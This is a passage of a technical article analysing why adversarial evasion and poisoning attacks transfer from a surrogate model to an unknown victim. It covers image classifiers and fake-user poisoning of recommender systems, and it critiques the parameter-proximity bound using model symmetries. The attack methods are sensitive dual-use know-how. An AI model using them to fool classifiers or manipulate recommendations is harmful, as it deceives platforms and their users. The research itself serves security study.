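# Why attacks crafted on a surrogate model transfer to an unknown victim model: parameter-proximity arguments and their limits

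## The surrogate, the victim and the transfer problem

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an attack on one machine-learning model and then uses it against another. Most methods for finding an attack need the internals of the target model, which the owners of malware filters, recommendation engines and commercial image classifiers rarely publish. The attacker therefore develops the attack on a model whose internals are available. This succeeds often enough to be a security problem, even when the two models differ in design and training data. Researchers still disagree about why it works.

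### Models, losses and gradients

A model here is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixel values of an image and the output a score for each possible label. The parameter vector θ is a list of numbers, often very long, that determines how the function turns inputs into outputs. To train the model, the developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs on the training data are wrong and low when they are right, and runs an algorithm that changes θ in many small steps to reduce the loss.

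The gradient of a quantity with respect to a vector lists how fast the quantity changes as each entry of the vector changes, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and steps against it. An attacker who wants to spoil the output for one image holds θ fixed, computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input x, and steps along it. The two gradients are easy to confuse, but a fact about how the loss responds to changes in the input may not hold for changes in the parameters.

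Distance between two parameter vectors means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Researchers often measure changes to an image by the largest change to any single pixel instead, and write the permitted maximum as ε.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker can inspect the surrogate model, which has parameters θ_s, but does not know the parameters θ_v of the victim model, which is the real target. An attack transfers if it is optimised on the surrogate and also succeeds on the victim.

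An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model, for instance by slightly altering the pixels of a photograph so that the model mislabels it. A poisoning attack changes the data on which a model trains. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) wrote both as one optimisation problem, in which the attacker adjusts a sample, within limits on what may change, to optimise an objective. Their attacker maximises the objective, while the attacker in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* by Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) minimises it. Here the attacker always minimises an attack loss A(θ), which is lower when the attack works better on the model with parameters θ. For evasion, A(θ) is the negative of the classification loss on the changed input.

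Poisoning complicates transfer because it changes the parameters of both models. In the recommender-system attack described by Xie and colleagues, the attacker registers a limited number of fake users, whose invented histories are meant to make the system recommend certain items to real people. To evaluate a set of fake histories, the attacker has to train the surrogate on the real and fake data together and then compute the attack loss on the trained model. The optimisation therefore contains a training run, and every edit to the fake data changes θ_s. It also changes θ_v once the platform retrains, but the attacker cannot observe the new value.

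*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) sets out a strict threat model, meaning a statement of what an attacker knows and may do. The attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients, but not the victim's parameters or gradients, and sends the victim no queries while building the attack.

The attacker's other knowledge varies from paper to paper. Demontis and colleagues consider whether the attacker knows the training data, the model's input features, the learning algorithm and its loss, and the learned parameters. Their black-box attacker knows only the features, and trains a surrogate on separately collected data, ideally from the same source as the victim's. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who has the real user data, perhaps scraped from public profiles, but knows nothing about the victim model. This difference matters when explaining transfer, because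 shared training data may be part of the reason the same attack works on both models.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and needs no surrogate. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim and uses its outputs, which may be scores or only labels, to refine the attack. The term "black-box" can refer to different settings. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use it for an attacker who can observe the victim's outputs, while Awad and colleagues also apply it to one who cannot.

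Copying a model through its answers combines querying with transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic inputs to a remote classifier, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and built the attack on the substitute. The attack still had to transfer to the victim, but training on the victim's labels had already moved the substitute's decision boundaries towards the victim's. Its success therefore does less to explain why two independently trained models should share a weakness.

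### Two classifiers in two dimensions

In a simple example, the surrogate and the victim each label a two-feature input as positive or negative by the sign of the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two weights are the only parameters. The surrogate's weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the victim's are (0.6, 0.8). These weight vectors are 0.28 apart, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. Both classifiers give the input (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.7 and correctly label it as positive.

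Let the classification loss for a positive input be minus the score. The attack loss is then the score, which the attacker wants below zero. The gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is the weight vector, so the surrogate's score falls fastest in the direction opposite to (0.8, 0.6). If the attacker can move the input by a distance of at most 0.75, the best change is (−0.6, −0.45), which takes the input to (−0.1, 0.05) and lowers the surrogate's score from 0.7 to −0.05.

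*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the new score is the old score plus the dot product of the weights with the change to the input. For the victim, this gives 0.7 − 0.72 = −0.02. The attack transfers, but only just, even though we used nothing about the victim to construct it. We now turn the victim's weights further from the surrogate's, keeping their length at 1, and apply the same change to the same input.

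| Victim's weights | Angle to surrogate | Distance to surrogate | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0° | 0 | 0.70 | −0.05 | attack succeeds |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 16° | 0.28 | 0.70 | −0.02 | attack succeeds |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 37° | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.02 | attack fails |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 90° | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no effect at all |

At 37 degrees the attack still lowers the victim's score considerably, but it would have needed a step of 0.80 in the same direction to succeed. At a right angle, a step of any length in this direction would leave the score unchanged.

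The example can also be described in terms of decision boundaries, the lines where the score is zero. Along the attack direction, the surrogate's boundary lies 0.70 from the input, the boundary of the victim at 16 degrees lies 0.73 away, and that of the victim at 37 degrees lies 0.78 away. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured such gaps in real models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For neural networks that classify handwritten digits, the surrogate's boundary lay on average 1.64 from the input along the attack direction, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. Their attacks had a length of 5, enough to go well past both boundaries.

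The four victims in the table fit the proximity argument, which holds that nearness of parameters decides whether an attack transfers, but a fifth victim does not. Its weights, (8, 6), lie at a distance of 9 from the surrogate's, much farther than any in the table, yet it gives every input the same label as the surrogate, so the attack always succeeds on it.

### How to measure transfer

The usual measure for evasion attacks is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the victim labels wrongly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares a large collection of attacks on this measure under equal conditions. One attack takes ten small gradient steps and changes no pixel by more than 16 of 255 levels. When crafted on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, the older convolutional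 network VGG-16 on 36.5%, and the vision transformer ViT on 7.5%. A single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. A high success rate on the surrogate therefore does not reliably predict transfer, and an attack can fit its surrogate too closely.

Much depends on what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label; a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs the particular label that the attacker chose, and the attack loss is then the classification loss computed with that label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they built untargeted attacks on one classifier by optimisation and tried them on another, between 61%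 and 95% succeeded. The chosen label of a targeted attack carried over in 0 to 4% of cases. (Their changes to the images were also larger than those in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, so the success rates of the two papers are not comparable.)

A success rate needs to be compared with the victim's error rate without an attack, because classifiers make mistakes anyway. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that one deliberately crude classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the images altered to fool a small neural network. The same classifier mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered images, so the alterations did not raise its error rate. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, most of the gradient-based attacks score between 39% and 44% against one specially hardened classifier, although the same attacks differ widely against VGG-16, so much of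 the score against the hardened classifier is probably ordinary error.

Two common remedies are to test only on images that every model labels correctly and to add random noise to the images as a control, which checks that the direction of the change matters and not just its size. Liu and colleagues did both, using five classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues used the noise control. For poisoning, the natural baseline is a model trained on clean data. Xie and colleagues took an existing attack that promotes five random items in a film-rating dataset and counted how often those items reached a user's top ten. Relative to clean training, the count rose by 32% on the surrogate and by 16%, 22% and 18% on three victims of other types, so about half of the effect transferred.

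### How transfer came to notice

Researchers have attacked models through surrogates since the start of the modern literature on the subject. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They trained their surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector's training set contained, and the resulting attacks evaded the detector almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of it. The surrogate used labels from the detector, but true labels gave similar results.

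Szegedy and colleagues found in December 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. This surprised them, since one would expect the exact change that fools a network to depend on accidents of its training. They split a set of handwritten digits into halves, trained networks on each half, and altered test images until one network mislabelled all of them. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, mislabelled 26.2% of these images. A network with the same architecture, trained on the other half, mislabelled 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they made the changes about 40% larger, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. In this small experiment, at least, sharing training data increased transfer more than sharing an architecture did.

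A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because networks behave almost linearly, much like the classifiers in the example above, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

By 2016 transfer had become a practical method of attack. The copying attack of Papernot and colleagues made a classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabel 84.24% of altered images. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the approach beyond neural networks. With 800 queries to each, they made models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of altered images. They also found that attacks transfer between quite different kinds of model. For example, a decision tree mislabelled 87.42% of the images altered to fool a logistic regression. In November of that year, Liu and colleagues needed no queries to build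 their attacks, because they used public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. When they sent the finished images to the commercial service Clarifai, most of the untargeted attacks succeeded, though they knew neither its model nor its training data.

Transfer is common but not automatic. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of the handwritten-digit task on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, even though both learn the task well and can be attacked directly. For an attack to transfer, two models must therefore share more than a task and a vulnerability to direct attack.

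## The argument that nearby parameters make attacks transfer

If the attack loss changes only gradually as a model's parameters change, and the victim's parameters lie close to the surrogate's, then an attack that works on the surrogate cannot do much worse on the victim. Xie and colleagues formalised this idea in a short proposition to explain why their attack on recommender systems should work on models other than their surrogate. The proof uses a standard inequality from optimisation theory and is not specific to recommenders.

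### Premises and conclusion

The argument has four premises.

1. The surrogate and the victim have their parameters in one space, so that the difference θ_v − θ_s makes sense.
2. The distance ‖θ_v − θ_s‖ is at most r.
3. The attack loss is the same function A of the parameters for both models.
4. A is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters move.

It follows that

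A(θ_v) ≤ A(θ_s) + r‖∇A(θ_s)‖ + βr²/2.

Here ∇A(θ_s) is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the surrogate, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The attacker can compute A(θ_s) and its gradient from the surrogate alone, but must get the values of r and β from another source.

Xie and colleagues state the second and fourth premises as assumptions. The first and third are implicit in their notation, which subtracts one parameter vector from the other and uses one symbol for the attack loss on both models. The third premise is stronger than it looks. A matrix-factorisation recommender has a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and it predicts the score for a user and an item by taking the dot product of their embeddings. LightGCN, one of the victims in Xie and colleagues' experiments, first mixes each embedding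 with those of the users or items that the data connect to it. The two models can therefore recommend different items when given identical embeddings, so the attack loss could differ between them even when the distance between their parameters is zero.

For a poisoning attack, the second premise is about the surrogate and victim after both have trained on the fake data. Their parameters therefore have to stay close while the attacker edits that data, or at least end up close.

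### Lipschitz continuity and smoothness

A function A is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number G such that |A(θ) − A(θ′)| ≤ G‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of parameter vectors. Its value then changes by at most G per unit of distance. Garrigos and Gower (2024) prove in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that a differentiable function satisfies this bound exactly when the norm of its gradient is at most G everywhere.

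Smoothness is the same condition applied to the gradient: ‖∇A(θ) − ∇A(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖. If A has second derivatives, this bounds its curvature in every direction between −β and β. A smoother function has a smaller β.

Neither Lipschitz continuity nor smoothness implies the other. The function θ² has a constant curvature of 2, so it is 2-smooth, but it is not Lipschitz continuous because its slope grows without limit. The absolute value |θ| is Lipschitz continuous because its slope is never steeper than 1, but it is not β-smooth for any β because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

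Lipschitz continuity gives a simpler version of the argument. With G in place of β, the definition leads directly to

A(θ_v) ≤ A(θ_s) + Gr.

The number G has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the space. The smooth version uses the slope at the surrogate instead, which the attacker can measure and try to reduce, at the price of a term that grows with the square of the distance. (Smoothness also appears in a different kind of bound on transfer: *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses smoothness in the input, together with the similarity of the two models' input gradients, and needs no closeness of parameters.)

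### Deriving the bound

Let ζ = θ_v − θ_s, and consider the straight line from the surrogate to the victim. Its points are θ_s + tζ, with t running from 0 to 1. At each point the attack loss changes at the rate ∇A(θ_s + tζ)·ζ, and adding up these changes gives the whole difference between the two models:

A(θ_v) = A(θ_s) + ∫₀¹ ∇A(θ_s + tζ)·ζ dt.

The next step splits the gradient at each point into the gradient at the surrogate and the amount by which it has changed since:

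A(θ_v) = A(θ_s) + ∇A(θ_s)·ζ + ∫₀¹ [∇A(θ_s + tζ) − ∇A(θ_s)]·ζ dt.

The point θ_s + tζ lies at a distance of t‖ζ‖ from the surrogate, so by smoothness the vector in square brackets has a length of at most βt‖ζ‖. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The integrand is therefore at most βt‖ζ‖², and since the integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half,

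A(θ_v) ≤ A(θ_s) + ∇A(θ_s)·ζ + β‖ζ‖²/2.

This is the quadratic upper bound. Garrigos and Gower prove it in the same way, and Xie and colleagues start from it. The attacker does not know the direction of ζ and has to allow for the worst one. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz again replaces ∇A(θ_s)·ζ with ‖∇A(θ_s)‖‖ζ‖, and the second premise replaces ‖ζ‖ with r, which completes the proof.

The smoothness has to hold along the whole line between the models, even if no training run would produce the models in between. Given only these premises, the bound cannot be improved, because the attack loss on the victim equals the bound when the victim lies exactly in the direction of the gradient, at distance r, and the loss curves upwards at rate β all the way.

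### A numerical example

Suppose a model has two labels, and let A be minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the attacker's target label. The attack succeeds when this probability exceeds one half, or equivalently when A is below 0.693. Suppose also that A(θ_s) = 0.2 (a probability of 82%), the gradient at the surrogate has length 0.5, and β = 10.

| Radius r | Gradient term | Curvature term | Bound on A(θ_v) | Success guaranteed? |
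|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.70 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.70 | no |
| 10 | 5 | 500 | 505.2 | no |

The bound guarantees success only for r below about 0.27. An attack may well transfer to a victim further away, but the bound does not explain why. At r = 10, the bound is useless to the attacker because it allows the victim to give the attacker's label a probability of practically zero. The Lipschitz version grows more slowly, but if the gradient's norm never exceeds 2, the bound at this radius is 20.2, which is just as useless.

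A better attack on the surrogate extends the guarantee only a little. If the attacker reduced the gradient to zero and left everything else unchanged, the guarantee would hold up to a radius of 0.31. If the surrogate loss were also zero, it would hold up to 0.37. A larger radius requires a smaller β.

The loss at the surrogate also limits the size of the gradient there. For a smooth loss that never falls below zero, Garrigos and Gower show that the squared length of the gradient is at most 2β times the loss. In the example, the gradient therefore has a length of at most 2, and an attack that brings the surrogate loss close to zero also makes the gradient small. The gradient term matters more when poisoning recommenders, where fake users who number 1% of the real ones can change the recommendations only slightly, so the attack loss stays far from its minimum.

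### Why the parameters of two recommenders might be close

Xie and colleagues defend the second premise by arguing that most recommenders, whatever their training loss, learn an embedding for each user and each item from the same record of who interacted with what. Retraining different models on the same data should therefore lead to solutions within a fairly constrained region of the embedding space. They conclude that it is reasonable to assume the victim lies within a small distance of the surrogate.

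This supports the existence of some radius, but not a small one. For some victims, we can derive a radius from the training loss. The surrogate in most of their experiments is WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model whose training loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared lengths of all embeddings. The rest of the loss is never negative, so any model whose total loss is at most τ lies within √(τ/λ) of the origin, and two such models lie within 2√(τ/λ) of each other. But this distance is comparable to the size of the whole parameter vector, and the derivation does not cover victims that train on a different loss.

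The attack radius in their experiments is 0.05, which they chose after trying five values between 0.005 and 0.2, not by measuring the distance to any victim. Their film-rating dataset has 6,014 users and 3,232 films, so the parameter vector contains more than 9,000 embeddings. If a total difference of 0.05 is spread evenly over them, each embedding may differ by only about 0.0005. For comparison, when a matrix-factorisation model predicts a score of 1, the lengths of the user and film embeddings must multiply to at least 1. Separately trained models would have to agree on nearly every embedding to three decimal places, and a shared embedding space is no reason to expect that.

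### From the worst victim to the worst neighbour

The idea of attacking a whole neighbourhood of models is older than the proposition. In a poisoning attack, the attacker cannot control the random starting point of the victim's training, its training algorithm or its architecture, and any of these can lead to a different θ_v. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, therefore considered the set of all models with a training loss of at most τ on the poisoned data. The worst member of this set, from the attacker's point of view, is the one with the highest attack loss. Their ideal attacker chooses the poisoned data so as to make the attack loss of this worst member as low as possible:

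minimise over the poisoned data: the maximum of A(θ) over all θ with training loss ≤ τ.

If the attack succeeds on the well-trained model where it performs worst, it succeeds on every well-trained model, however far that model's parameters are from the surrogate's. Nobody knows how to search the whole set of well-trained models, so He and colleagues instead train one surrogate on the poisoned data and look for the parameters with the highest attack loss within a small ball around it. Xie and colleagues adapt both the ideal problem and this replacement to the discrete histories of fake users.

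The two papers justify the replacement in almost the same way. He and colleagues write that a shifted model is "still likely to fall into" the set of well-trained models because it has not moved far. Xie and colleagues presume the same of the region around their surrogate. If the whole ball does lie inside the set, the worst model in the ball gives a lower limit on the attack loss of the worst victim, because the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over all of it. But the attacker needs an upper limit, and for that the set has to lie inside the ball, with every well-trained model within r of the surrogate.

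A made-up example with a single parameter shows how large the difference can be. Every value of θ between 0 and 4 gives a well-trained model, the surrogate is at θ = 1, and the attack loss is 0.1θ². The worst model within 0.05 of the surrogate has an attack loss of about 0.11, while the worst model in the whole set, at θ = 4, has an attack loss of 1.6. The ball lies entirely inside the set, as both papers require, but most of the possible victims are outside the ball, so its worst case doesn't bound their attack loss.

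Some evidence suggests that even the containment they do assume fails at modest distances. Xie et al. found that their attack weakens when the radius is too large, and they suggest that the shifted model may then depart from the recommender's training objective. He et al. acknowledge a further limit, which is that the replacement searches only among models with the surrogate's architecture, although they report that it also helps against other architectures. They present it as an approximation supported by experiments and do not claim that it bounds the worst case.

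### The one-step estimate

Even within a small ball, finding the highest attack loss is hard when the model has many parameters. Both attacks use a shortcut from a method for training ordinary models, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. That method looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss, in the hope that the model will then do better on new data. To estimate the highest loss in the neighbourhood, it treats the loss as a straight slope. A linear function on a ball is highest where the direction of the gradient meets the edge, so the estimated worst point is

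θ_s + r∇A(θ_s)/‖∇A(θ_s)‖.

In the recommender attack, the attacker begins each round by training the surrogate on the real and fake data. The attacker then computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the parameters and uses it to move the parameters to the estimated worst point. At that point, the attacker computes how changes in the fake data would affect the attack loss, then edits the fake data to lower the loss.

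(He and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both print the formula with a multiplication by the length of the gradient where Foret and colleagues divide by it. With a gradient of length 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, the printed formula would give a step of 0.0125, and with a gradient of length 10 a step of 5, far outside the ball. This is probably a misprint.)

The linear estimate of the highest attack loss in the ball is A(θ_s) + r‖∇A(θ_s)‖. These are the first two terms of the bound, which is why Xie and colleagues describe their attack as effectively minimising it. The estimate leaves out the curvature term, which in the numerical example accounts for a third of the increase at r = 0.05 and ten elevenths at r = 1.

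The estimated worst point can also be far from the true one. An example is the two-parameter attack loss A(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.5a + 5b², with the surrogate at a = b = 0. The surrogate's loss, the gradient's length and β are the same as in the example above. The gradient points along a, and the loss has no curvature in that direction. At r = 0.05, the one-step point is the true maximum. At r = 1, the one-step point has a loss of 0.70, while the highest loss in the ball is 5.21 and lies almost exactly along b. An attacker who checked only the one-step point would conclude that the attack is nearly safe at this radius.

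Foret and colleagues tested the single-step shortcut by also training an image classifier with two, three or five smaller steps. For most of the training, one step found nearly as high a loss as several. Near the end it did worse, with an estimated rise in loss within the ball of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.26 for five steps. But each figure comes from a network trained with that number of steps, so the networks differ as well as the searches. In *1st-Order Magic*, Tiwary and Aananth (2024) measured all the networks with the same one-step rule and found the multi-step ones about twice as sharp, with wide error margins. Differences between the networks therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

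Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined the direction of the step. They proved that if the loss curves upwards in every direction, then beyond a certain distance the gradient at the one-step point is a better guide to the highest nearby loss than the gradient at the surrogate, unless the two are parallel. Some mixtures of the two are better still. Their plots from training a ResNet-18 show that even the improved direction is often inaccurate.

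All of these measurements concern the training loss, whose gradient shrinks as training converges, so curvature dominates. A surrogate is not trained to minimise the attack loss, so the gradient of that loss may stay large, and the linear estimate may then be more accurate. Tiwary and Aananth found that a more thorough search for the worst point hardly changed their networks' accuracy on new images (97.3% with one step and 97.4% with five), so a method built on this shortcut can evidently work for reasons other than how accurately it finds the worst neighbour.

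### Linear models with hinge loss

The argument is sound for some simple models, such as a linear classifier with hinge loss. For weights θ and an input x with label y = 1 or −1, the loss is max(1 − y(x·θ), 0), which is above 1 exactly when the classifier gets the label wrong. The loss is not smooth, because it has a kink where it reaches zero, but it is Lipschitz continuous, so the simpler version of the bound applies.

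Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that closeness in parameters and closeness in loss imply each other for these models. Suppose two weight vectors are a distance D apart, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If the absolute values of every input's entries add up to at most q, then the two losses differ by at most qD on any input. The proof also works if q is only a limit on the largest absolute value among the entries.

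This is enough to show that the attack transfers to one of the two-dimensional classifiers from the previous section. The surrogate has weights (0.8, 0.6), and the attack moved a positive input to (−0.1, 0.05), where the surrogate's hinge loss is 1.05. The victim with weights (0.6, 0.8) is at distance 0.4, and the largest entry of the altered input is 0.1 in absolute value, so the victim's loss can be lower by at most 0.04. Its loss is therefore at least 1.01, and since any loss above 1 means the input is misclassified, the attack must transfer. The victim with weights (0.28, 0.96) is at distance 0.88, so its loss is only guaranteed to be at least 0.96, which is too low to guarantee transfer. The attack failed on that victim.

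Conversely, suppose the absolute weights of each model add up to at most R. If the two losses differ by at most δ on every possible input, then the distance D between the models is at most Rδ. Suya and colleagues prove this with an input whose entries all have size 1/R, with signs chosen so that every difference between the weights shifts the score in the same direction. On this input the losses differ by exactly D/R, so D/R is at most δ.

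The result concerns losses. The distant classifier with weights (8, 6) agrees with the surrogate on every label but has different losses. On the input (1/14, 1/14) with a negative label, its hinge loss is 2 and the surrogate's is 1.1. Closeness is therefore necessary for two classifiers to agree in loss, but not for them to agree on labels.

Linear models also provide a reason, missing from the worst-model argument, for all well-trained models to lie in one ball. If the developer adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the average hinge loss, the total is strongly convex, which means it rises at least as fast as a parabola in every direction from a single lowest point. The standard inequalities, given by Garrigos and Gower, imply that a model whose training loss is within δ of the minimum lies within √(2δ/μ) of that point. With μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this radius is 0.14. An attacker who trains the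 surrogate to the minimum on the same data and with the same penalty therefore knows that every well-trained victim lies in a small ball around it, and the worst model in that ball is a true upper limit.

This requires considerable knowledge about the victim. Suya and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data and the details of the training process, because they aim to steer the victim towards a chosen set of weights rather than attack an unknown model. Their attack repeatedly adds the data point on which the current model's loss most exceeds that of the chosen model. In their experiments on two handwritten digits, the largest difference in loss and the Euclidean distance to the chosen weights both fell as the attack added more points. Matrix factorisation, the surrogate Xie and colleagues use, falls outside this case because its score multiplies one set of parameters by another.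 The training loss is therefore not convex and may not have a single lowest point.

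## Do independently trained models lie close together?

The second premise of the proximity argument is that the victim's parameters lie within a distance r of the surrogate's. This can be proved for some simple models. But in neural networks and most recommenders, two parameter vectors can lie far apart and still describe exactly the same model.

### Training losses with a single minimum

Suppose a developer trains a model on n examples by minimising the average loss plus a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖². Suppose also that the loss on each example is convex in the parameters θ and changes by at most G per unit of distance in parameter space. As with the hinge-loss classifiers above, the total is strongly convex and has a single minimum, so the random starting point of training does not affect where it ends. The surrogate and the victim can then differ only if their training data differ.

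Let F be the total for one dataset and F′ the total after the developer replaces a single example. Their minima are θ̂ and θ̂′, a distance D apart. By strong convexity,

F(θ̂′) − F(θ̂) ≥ μD²/2 and F′(θ̂) − F′(θ̂′) ≥ μD²/2.

When we add the two inequalities, the penalty and the n − 1 shared examples cancel on the left. What remains there is the change in loss on the old example and on the new one between the two minima, divided by n. Each change is at most GD, so μD² ≤ 2GD/n, and therefore

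D ≤ 2G/(μn).

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, G is 1. With μ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, replacing one example moves the minimum by at most 0.02, and replacing ten moves it by at most 0.2. The bound depends on the strength of the penalty as much as on the amount of data, so if a developer weakens the penalty as the dataset grows, with μ = 1/n, the bound stays at 2G.

An attacker who collects separate data replaces all the examples, and the bound becomes 2G/μ = 20. This bound is useless because every minimum lies within G/μ = 10 of the origin, so no two can be more than 20 apart. But if both datasets are random samples from the same source, most of the differences between them cancel in the average gradient, and its random error shrinks like G/√n. Under strong convexity, a gradient error of size g shifts the minimum by at most g/μ, so the typical distance between the two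 minima is at most about 2G/(μ√n). This is 0.63 for 1,000 examples and 0.063 for 100,000. For models of this kind, the second premise is reasonable if the attacker uses the same input features, loss and penalty as the victim.

### The mirror image of a recommender

The parameter-proximity argument fails at its first step for matrix factorisation, because the training loss is not convex. Take a recommender with one user and one item, whose embeddings are single numbers u and v, and suppose the score uv should be 1. With a small penalty, the training loss is (1 − uv)² + 0.1(u² + v²). It has two minima, at u = v = 0.95 and u = v = −0.95, both with a loss of 0.19. Halfway between them, at u = v = 0, the loss is 1, whereas a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

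The same thing happens in a full-sized model. Xie and colleagues use WRMF as their surrogate. Its training loss depends only on the scores, which are dot products of user and item embeddings, and on a penalty on the embeddings' lengths. If we reverse the sign of every number in every embedding, the scores stay the same because the two minus signs cancel, and the lengths don't change either. The reversed model −θ therefore has the same training loss as θ and recommends the same items to everyone, but it lies at a distance of 2‖θ‖ from θ.

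On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, the model has 9,246 embeddings, excluding those of the few fake users. If each has length 1, the parameter vector has length √9,246, or about 96, and its mirror image is about 192 away, some 3,800 times the attack radius of 0.05. The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed length, because the mirror image would fall within 0.05 only if the embeddings had a typical length of at most about 0.00026, and no score could then exceed one ten-millionth.

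Ordinary training is as likely to produce the mirrored model as the original. Developers usually draw the starting embeddings from a distribution symmetric around zero, so a starting point and its mirror image are equally likely. The gradient of the training loss at −θ is minus the gradient at θ, so training from the mirrored start on the same data in the same order follows the mirrored path and ends at the mirrored model.

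This limits how often separately initialised models can be close together. A training run that produces a victim θ_v was equally likely to produce −θ_v. The squared distances from the surrogate θ_s to these two models add up to 2‖θ_s‖² + 2‖θ_v‖², so they cannot both be small. If the embeddings have unit length, at least one of the two models is 136 or more from the surrogate. The distance between surrogate and victim is therefore at least 136 in at least half of all cases, even if the attacker and the platform train the same architecture on the same data.

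Choosing a larger radius does not help. The model whose embeddings are all zero gives every item the same score, so no attack can promote anything on it, and its distance from the surrogate is only 96. A ball large enough to contain the mirror image also contains this model, so a bound that holds throughout the ball cannot guarantee that an attack succeeds.

Reversing the signs is one of infinitely many such changes. Rotating all user and item embeddings together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the scores and the training loss stay the same. With a parameter vector of length 96, a rotation of only 0.03 degrees in a two-dimensional embedding space moves the parameters by 0.05, the full radius. A random rotation in any number of dimensions moves them by about 136. LightGCN's scores also stay the same, because it mixes embeddings by weighted sums, and rotating them before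 or after the mixing gives the same result.

The shared embedding space that Xie and colleagues appeal to therefore does not make the parameters close. The data can determine only the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, and the orientation of the whole set depends on the random initialization. The penalty does rule out some other changes. For example, doubling all user embeddings and halving all item embeddings would preserve the scores but change the penalty, so training determines the relative scale of the two.

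Fake data that promotes an item on the original model promotes it equally on the mirror image, because the attack loss depends only on the scores, which are the same for both models. The attack therefore transfers perfectly between models whose parameters are 192 apart, which the proximity argument cannot explain.

### Interchangeable hidden units

Neural networks have symmetries of their own. A hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, replaces the result by zero if it is negative, and passes it on with an outgoing weight. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output is

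3·max(0, x − 1) + 1·max(0, 2x).

Swapping the two terms does not change the output. If we list each unit's incoming weight, constant and outgoing weight, the parameters are (1, −1, 3, 2, 0, 1) in one order and (2, 0, 1, 1, −1, 3) in the other. These vectors are 3.46 apart but describe the same function.

The h hidden units in a layer can be ordered in h! ways without changing the function the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

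ReLU units can also be rescaled. If we multiply a unit's incoming weight and constant by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weight by c, the output does not change. In the example, the second unit could have the parameters (20, 0, 0.1) in place of (2, 0, 1), and a larger c would take it as far away as we like. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, argue that rescaling matters less than reordering when one compares trained networks. Training by stochastic gradient descent tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but it has no preference among the orders. (Rescaling has a second effect, on the sharpness of the loss, which concerns the smoothness premise.)

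### Distances and barriers between training runs

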